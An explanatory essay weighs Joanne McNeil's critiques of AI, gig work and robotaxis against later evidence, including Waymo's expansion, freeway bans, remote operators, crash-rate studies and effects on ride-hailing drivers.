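McNeil wanted a stronger, organised union response to AI, modelled on that of the Writers Guild of America, the American screenwriters' union, which was on strike from May to September 2023. Streaming pay and the size of writing staffs were at least as important in the strike as AI, though the interview presents it as a protest against automated writing. The guild did win terms on AI in its 2023 contract. AI cannot count as a writer, and its output cannot count as source material, which protects writers' credit and fees when a studio gives them an AI-generated draft. The studio must tell writers if any material it gives them is AI-generated. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require them to.

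The contract did not settle whether guild members' scripts could be used to train AI. The guild only reserved the right to argue that such use is illegal. It focused on who gets the credit and the money, and did not try to ban the technology.

Gig workers could not simply copy this. Screenwriters are employees with a union that can shut down production, whereas American labour law gives independent contractors no right to bargain collectively. Since McNeil's talk, Massachusetts and California have made exceptions for ride-hailing drivers, the first by a ballot in November 2024 and the second by a law in October 2025, but neither exception helps moderators in Nairobi.

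### Other people's words

McNeil's objection to training data was more personal than the screenwriters'. She asked the interviewer to imagine that he had posted a Twitter thread ten years ago, after his mother's death, and that the compassionate replies he received were now in ChatGPT's training data. If somebody then asked the chatbot what to say to a friend whose mother had died, it would generate a variation on those replies. McNeil called this exploitative and desensitising.

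ChatGPT plausibly learned from tweets. Elon Musk said in December 2022 that OpenAI, its developer, had been using Twitter's database for training and that he had paused its access. The last step of the example is less likely, because a language model learns to predict the next word from an enormous number of texts and rarely reproduces a passage that appears only once in them. Its condolences would be an average of countless messages to the bereaved. But McNeil's objection applies even if no phrase can be traced to one person, because the people who wrote those messages were comforting a friend, and nobody asked them whether a company could make a product out of their words.

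McNeil wanted people to have clear rights over what they post on infrastructure that companies own. She also wanted new technical protocols to replace robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. McNeil complained that it puts the whole burden of protecting material on the user. The file is even less useful in her own example, because only a site's owner can edit it, so the bereaved son could not have used it. It also does nothing about pages already copied.

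Compliance with the file is also voluntary. Five days after the talk, Wired's *Perplexity Is a Bullshit Machine* (Mehrotra and Marchman, 2024) reported that the AI search company Perplexity appeared to be visiting pages that Wired's file had closed to it. Many publishers still rely on the file. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a year website owners had used it to close off more than a quarter of the most important, actively maintained sources in one widely used training collection.

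### Reading *Her* as a product plan

McNeil also had a new example of technology companies taking inspiration from science fiction. On 13 May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her". In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his virtual assistant, voiced by Scarlett Johansson. A week later, Johansson said she had turned down Altman's request to voice the product. OpenAI withdrew one of its voices, which it said belonged to a different actress.

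McNeil said that Altman lacked the most basic skills of critical analysis, since the film is not at all subtle about the danger. She argued that someone who likes the idea of replacing people sees the danger as a goal. The interviewer linked this to a well-known joke in which a novelist invents the Torment Nexus as a warning and a technology company proudly builds it. McNeil added that people in Silicon Valley have no original ideas and leaf through literature as if it were a menu. In her view, Musk is looking for something that sounds cool and might make him powerful.

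*Her* is a poor fit for the joke because it is more ambivalent than McNeil allowed. The assistant is kind and funny, the man is less isolated because he knew her, and the heartbreak comes when she outgrows him. An attentive viewer could still want to build her. The film comes closer to McNeil's own subject in its hero's job, which is writing intimate letters in an office for customers who send them as their own.

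### Costs, and benefits since

McNeil's last objection was environmental. She acknowledged that email and the web use energy too, but the world communicates through them, whereas AI "has not proved necessary in any field". She argued that AI was wrecking the environment and filling the web with rubbish, and she thought it was unlikely ever to bring benefits. She said her dream was a greener internet.

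AI's energy burden is real, though its size depends on what one counts. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres of every kind used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected that to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. A single question uses very little. Google (2025) put the median text request to its Gemini model at 0.24 watt-hours, so even ten billion such requests a day would use less than one terawatt-hour a year. Training, video and long-running tasks use much more than a typical question, so the agency's total is the better guide to the burden.

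Later events have undercut her claim about benefits, most clearly in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). In November AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, and mathematicians working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

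These results also bear on her idea that AI's failures always come back to human labour. Mowshowitz (October 2026) says in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It failed on most of them, and nobody had to step in and finish the proofs. But the model did learn from generations of mathematicians' work, so the half of her argument about training data still applies. Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners (September 2026) accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can solve major problems, but argued that the race to do so harms a discipline whose real aim is understanding.

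AI has produced fewer results in medicine. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a late-stage trial a drug for lung scarring that it had found with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if all goes well. In Utah, an AI from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions in October without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. These doctors are the kind of human stopgap that McNeil and Evans had discussed, but they are well paid, and the plan sets out in advance when their work will shrink.

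## 2025 and 2026: robotaxis spread, and her claims are tested

In the summer of 2025, Waymo extended its service area to Echo Park, the Los Angeles neighbourhood where McNeil lives, so she no longer had to go to Arizona to find driverless cars. Around the same time, she noticed a delivery robot in the neighbourhood for the first time and decided to follow it. *Waymo Money, Waymo Problems* (2025), her next piece about driverless cars, begins with that walk. The New York Review of Architecture published the essay on 1 October.

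It was the end of June, a few weeks after protests in Los Angeles against federal immigration raids on restaurants, car washes and other workplaces. Some of the most widely shared pictures showed Waymos covered in graffiti and on fire. Mayor Karen Bass said the federal government was using the city as a "test case" when it sent in the National Guard and the marines. McNeil thought Los Angeles could also be called a test case for the robots and robotaxis.

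In 2023, McNeil's main complaint was that the cars did not work as advertised. In the essay passage that Longreads reprinted, she still calls the AI a "charade", but she is more concerned with what it hides. She writes that Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Waymo, has over decades "acquired unprecedented control over public roads". Google's maps already affect where traffic goes and how people learn of wildfires and mudslides. McNeil argues that the novelty of Street View and Google Earth hid Google's growing power, and that Waymo's cars are the next step.

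This argument is stronger if the cars work, because a company needs working cars to dominate a city's transport.

On 23 October she discussed the essay with Paris Marx, the host of Tech Won't Save Us, who had also interviewed her in 2023. Marx (2025) describes the episode, *Silicon Valley Doesn't Know What Makes a Good City*, as a conversation about how delivery robots and robotaxis "recycle disproven claims" that technology will improve transport. The episode notes link to material on the Cruise accident and on an earlier one in which, according to the notes, Uber "scapegoated the backup driver". In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's backup driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge the company. Federal investigators blamed the driver for looking at her phone, but also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures.

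The notes also mention *Sleep Dealer*, Alex Rivera's 2008 film about workers in Mexico who operate robots in the United States over a network. Four months after the notes, Waymo told the Senate that some of the people who help its American cars work in the Philippines.

### Rain and freeways

After her rides in Chandler, McNeil had doubted that the cars were ready and said that they did not go out in the rain. The service has since grown much larger. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a fleet of 3,000 cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week in February. With the addition of Denver, San Diego and Tampa, the service reached 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). California alone accounted for about 357,000 rides a week that month, a state record, according to Hubbard's calculation from the regulator's data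 (*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). In late October the company began adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five markets, including the coast south of Los Angeles (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

McNeil's novel is set in Boston, where the fictional company AllOver operates in 2028. Boston was not among the 14 cities, though Waymo plans to go there.

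McNeil's remark about rain is wrong as a general rule. In Chandler, puddles had been enough reason to put a person at the wheel, but Waymo now sells rides in Miami, Orlando and Houston, where a service that stopped for every shower would hardly be worth running. Heavy rain can still stop it. On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and several robotaxis got stuck and caused traffic jams. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo suspended the service. Five days later, it paused service across the Bay Area before the next storm arrived. City officials were already asking everyone to avoid non-essential travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), so the second pause is weaker evidence of the software's limits than the first.

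Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. McNeil wrote in the essay that Waymos "do not (yet)" use them, and six weeks later the company opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area. It stopped them in May 2026, after videos showed its cars driving into roadworks. One passenger wrote that his car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that Waymo recalled its software, updated how the cars handle closures and construction, and returned to the freeways at the end of July.

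The update was not enough. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". It acted after three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nobody was hurt. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's restriction lasts until the company corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

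McNeil therefore underestimated how soon the cars would be useful to many people. But she was right to doubt that success on one kind of road, in one kind of weather, would carry over to other roads and weather.

### The people who answer the cars

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies about their remote operators. Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 on duty at any given time, or one for every 43 cars. Cruise had one for every 15 to 20 cars in 2023. If it takes five employees to staff one position around the clock, Waymo needs about 350 remote operators.

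Most of the companies insist that these workers only give advice. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, says its specialists "cannot remotely drive an Aurora vehicle" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's letter to Markey describes a similar system. A car that needs help sends a question to a pool of agents, and whoever is free answers it. The agent may just check whether the car is clean, or may suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the suggestion, and it usually resolves the question before anyone replies. The one exception to giving advice is that a specially trained agent can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo says nobody has used this tool outside training.

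Tesla's operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. McNeil's 2023 statement that remote operators "take control of a car" is therefore true of Tesla but, according to Waymo, not of Waymo.

The locations of Waymo's agents are closer to what McNeil described. She had placed Facebook's and Google's moderators in the American southwest and the Philippines. About half of Waymo's agents are in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half are in two cities in the Philippines, where outside vendors help supervise them. Of the seven companies, only Waymo uses operators abroad. Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, but they are employees with benefits, annual bonuses and shares. Companies can therefore use the technology without creating an underclass, because each decides what kind of job it offers.

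None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often remote staff step in, but California's regulator collects a partial figure from Waymo. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote team helped cars at 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about four for every 100 rides and one every 200 miles. Cruise's 2023 rate is not comparable because it included sessions that ended before a human had looked.

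The stops amount to about 73 an hour across California. Even if only half of Waymo's 70 agents dealt with them, each would handle about two an hour, and Waymo says an exchange typically lasts seconds. Either the agents spend most of their shifts waiting, or they also answer many questions that the state doesn't count.

A small team can also be overwhelmed. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. The company later said that a surge in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. This is the best example so far of McNeil's argument that AI's failures come back to human labour. The software could mostly handle the task, but cars still blocked streets because too few people were available to respond to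 the requests.

People can also introduce mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus while students were boarding. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote operator. All the companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### What the crash figures compare

Waymo told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. In her essay, McNeil calls this kind of data "skewed" because human drivers face all kinds of obstacles and weather, while Waymo avoided freeways and stayed within districts it had selected.

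That objection would be serious if Waymo's published studies compared its cars with all American drivers on all roads, but they don't. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, a team of Waymo researchers, studied 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving. They calculated the human crash rate by taking police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding those on freeways, and dividing by the estimated miles that people drove on the remaining roads.

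A county is still much larger than a geofence, so the researchers also adjust for where in the county the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and split their driving evenly between them, for an average of three. If a robotaxi does 80% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 3.6. Waymo's districts tend to be dense and busy, so this adjustment generally raises the human crash rate. Leaving out freeways also raises it, because they have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, but this makes the comparison fairer because the Waymo miles in the study were also on ordinary streets.

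On this basis, the paper found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. The last figure has a wide margin of error because such crashes are rare, but it is the most trustworthy of the three in one respect, since few serious injuries go unreported. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, whereas human drivers often don't call the police, so researchers have to estimate how many crashes are missing from police records.

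One better objection than McNeil's is that the cars are new and well maintained. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law-review article broadly in favour of the technology, points out that the average American vehicle is more than 12 years old, and that moving trips into newer conventional cars could itself save lives. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re addressed this in a study of insurance claims that compared Waymo with recent models that had modern safety features. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo still had about 90% fewer injury claims.

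Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or 17 years old. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi wants to know how the Waymo compares with a sober professional, and the studies do not include that comparison. They also come from Waymo or its partners, though the crash reports are public and outsiders can check the calculations. And 127 million miles are too few to settle how the death rates compare, since American crashes kill only a little more than one person per 100 million miles driven.

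McNeil's point about weather still holds, but less strongly. Waymo can suspend its service in a storm, while the human figures include people who drove through it, but such days are too few to account for a reduction of 80% or 90%. Her objection does apply to freeways, because nobody could tell from a good record on city streets how the cars would behave in a construction zone at speed.

### What happens to the drivers

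There is little direct evidence on how robotaxis have affected the pay of Uber and Lyft drivers, and hourly pay may not show the effect. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle found that when Uber raises fares, extra driving soon cancels the gain in hourly pay. The reverse can also happen. If robotaxis take passengers away, drivers wait longer between trips and earn less, until some quit and the rest get busier again. Hourly pay could then recover even though there is less work overall. Most new drivers leave within six months anyway, so this could happen without anyone being dismissed.

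If a driver completes two trips an hour, Waymo's 51,000 daily rides in California in September would have given roughly 3,200 drivers eight hours of work a day. The state has some 800,000 ride-hailing drivers, most of them part-time, so the loss is small overall, though it falls mainly on San Francisco and Los Angeles. Some of those passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. Low fares did not draw them at first. Obi, an app that compares fares, found in 2025 that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20 on average, roughly $5 more than an Uber.

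In *Wrong Way*, AllOver needs one seer for every car on the road. Waymo uses far fewer remote workers. Under the same assumption, its 400,000 weekly rides in February would have required about 1,200 human drivers at an average moment, and it had 70 remote agents on duty. Waymo also pays for mechanics, cleaners, electricians and security guards, and says it brings hundreds of jobs to the cities it serves. Fortune reported in February 2026 that gig workers were earning $24 for closing doors that passengers had left open.

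These jobs support McNeil's claim that automation creates hidden, badly understood work. But there are far fewer of them than there are drivers, and a driver who loses passengers in Los Angeles is unlikely to become a remote agent in the Philippines. For most people who do what Teresa did before AllOver, the greater risk is that the company won't need them at all.

### Who controls the street

*Regulating Robotaxis*, an article by legal scholars who want robotaxis to succeed, raises the same concern about concentrated power as McNeil. Large fleets are cheaper to run per car, and passengers prefer the service with the most cars nearby, so one company may end up with most of the market. Uber and Lyft cannot raise fares too far today because people can drive themselves or take a bus. If robotaxis displace those alternatives, they will no longer limit fares. The article's recommendations include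 letting any qualified company enter the market, banning contracts that lock customers in, requiring transparent fares that are the same for every rider, and limiting what companies do with the data from their cars' sensors.

This is a more precise version of McNeil's earlier point about how people come to depend on Uber. The article also argues for acting quickly, because governments can regulate a few small fleets much more easily than a service millions of people already depend on.

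The traffic data also support her. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 16 million miles in California with no passenger on board. That was 47.9% of their miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. For human ride-hailing drivers, a state estimate for 2018 put the share at about 39%. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or may have been preparing new areas, in which case the share could fall again. Whatever the reason, the empty driving also burdens other road users, who were not consulted about it.

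"Unprecedented control" is still too strong. Google Maps influences which streets people choose, but Alphabet does not decide who may use them. California's motor vehicle department took Waymo off the freeways with a single order. New York City let a pilot of eight Waymos expire on 31 March 2026, after the governor had withdrawn a proposal to allow commercial service (Zipper, 2026, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*). Los Angeles has less say than New York because state agencies issue the permits in California, so neither McNeil nor her city council had a vote when Waymo extended its service area to Echo Park.
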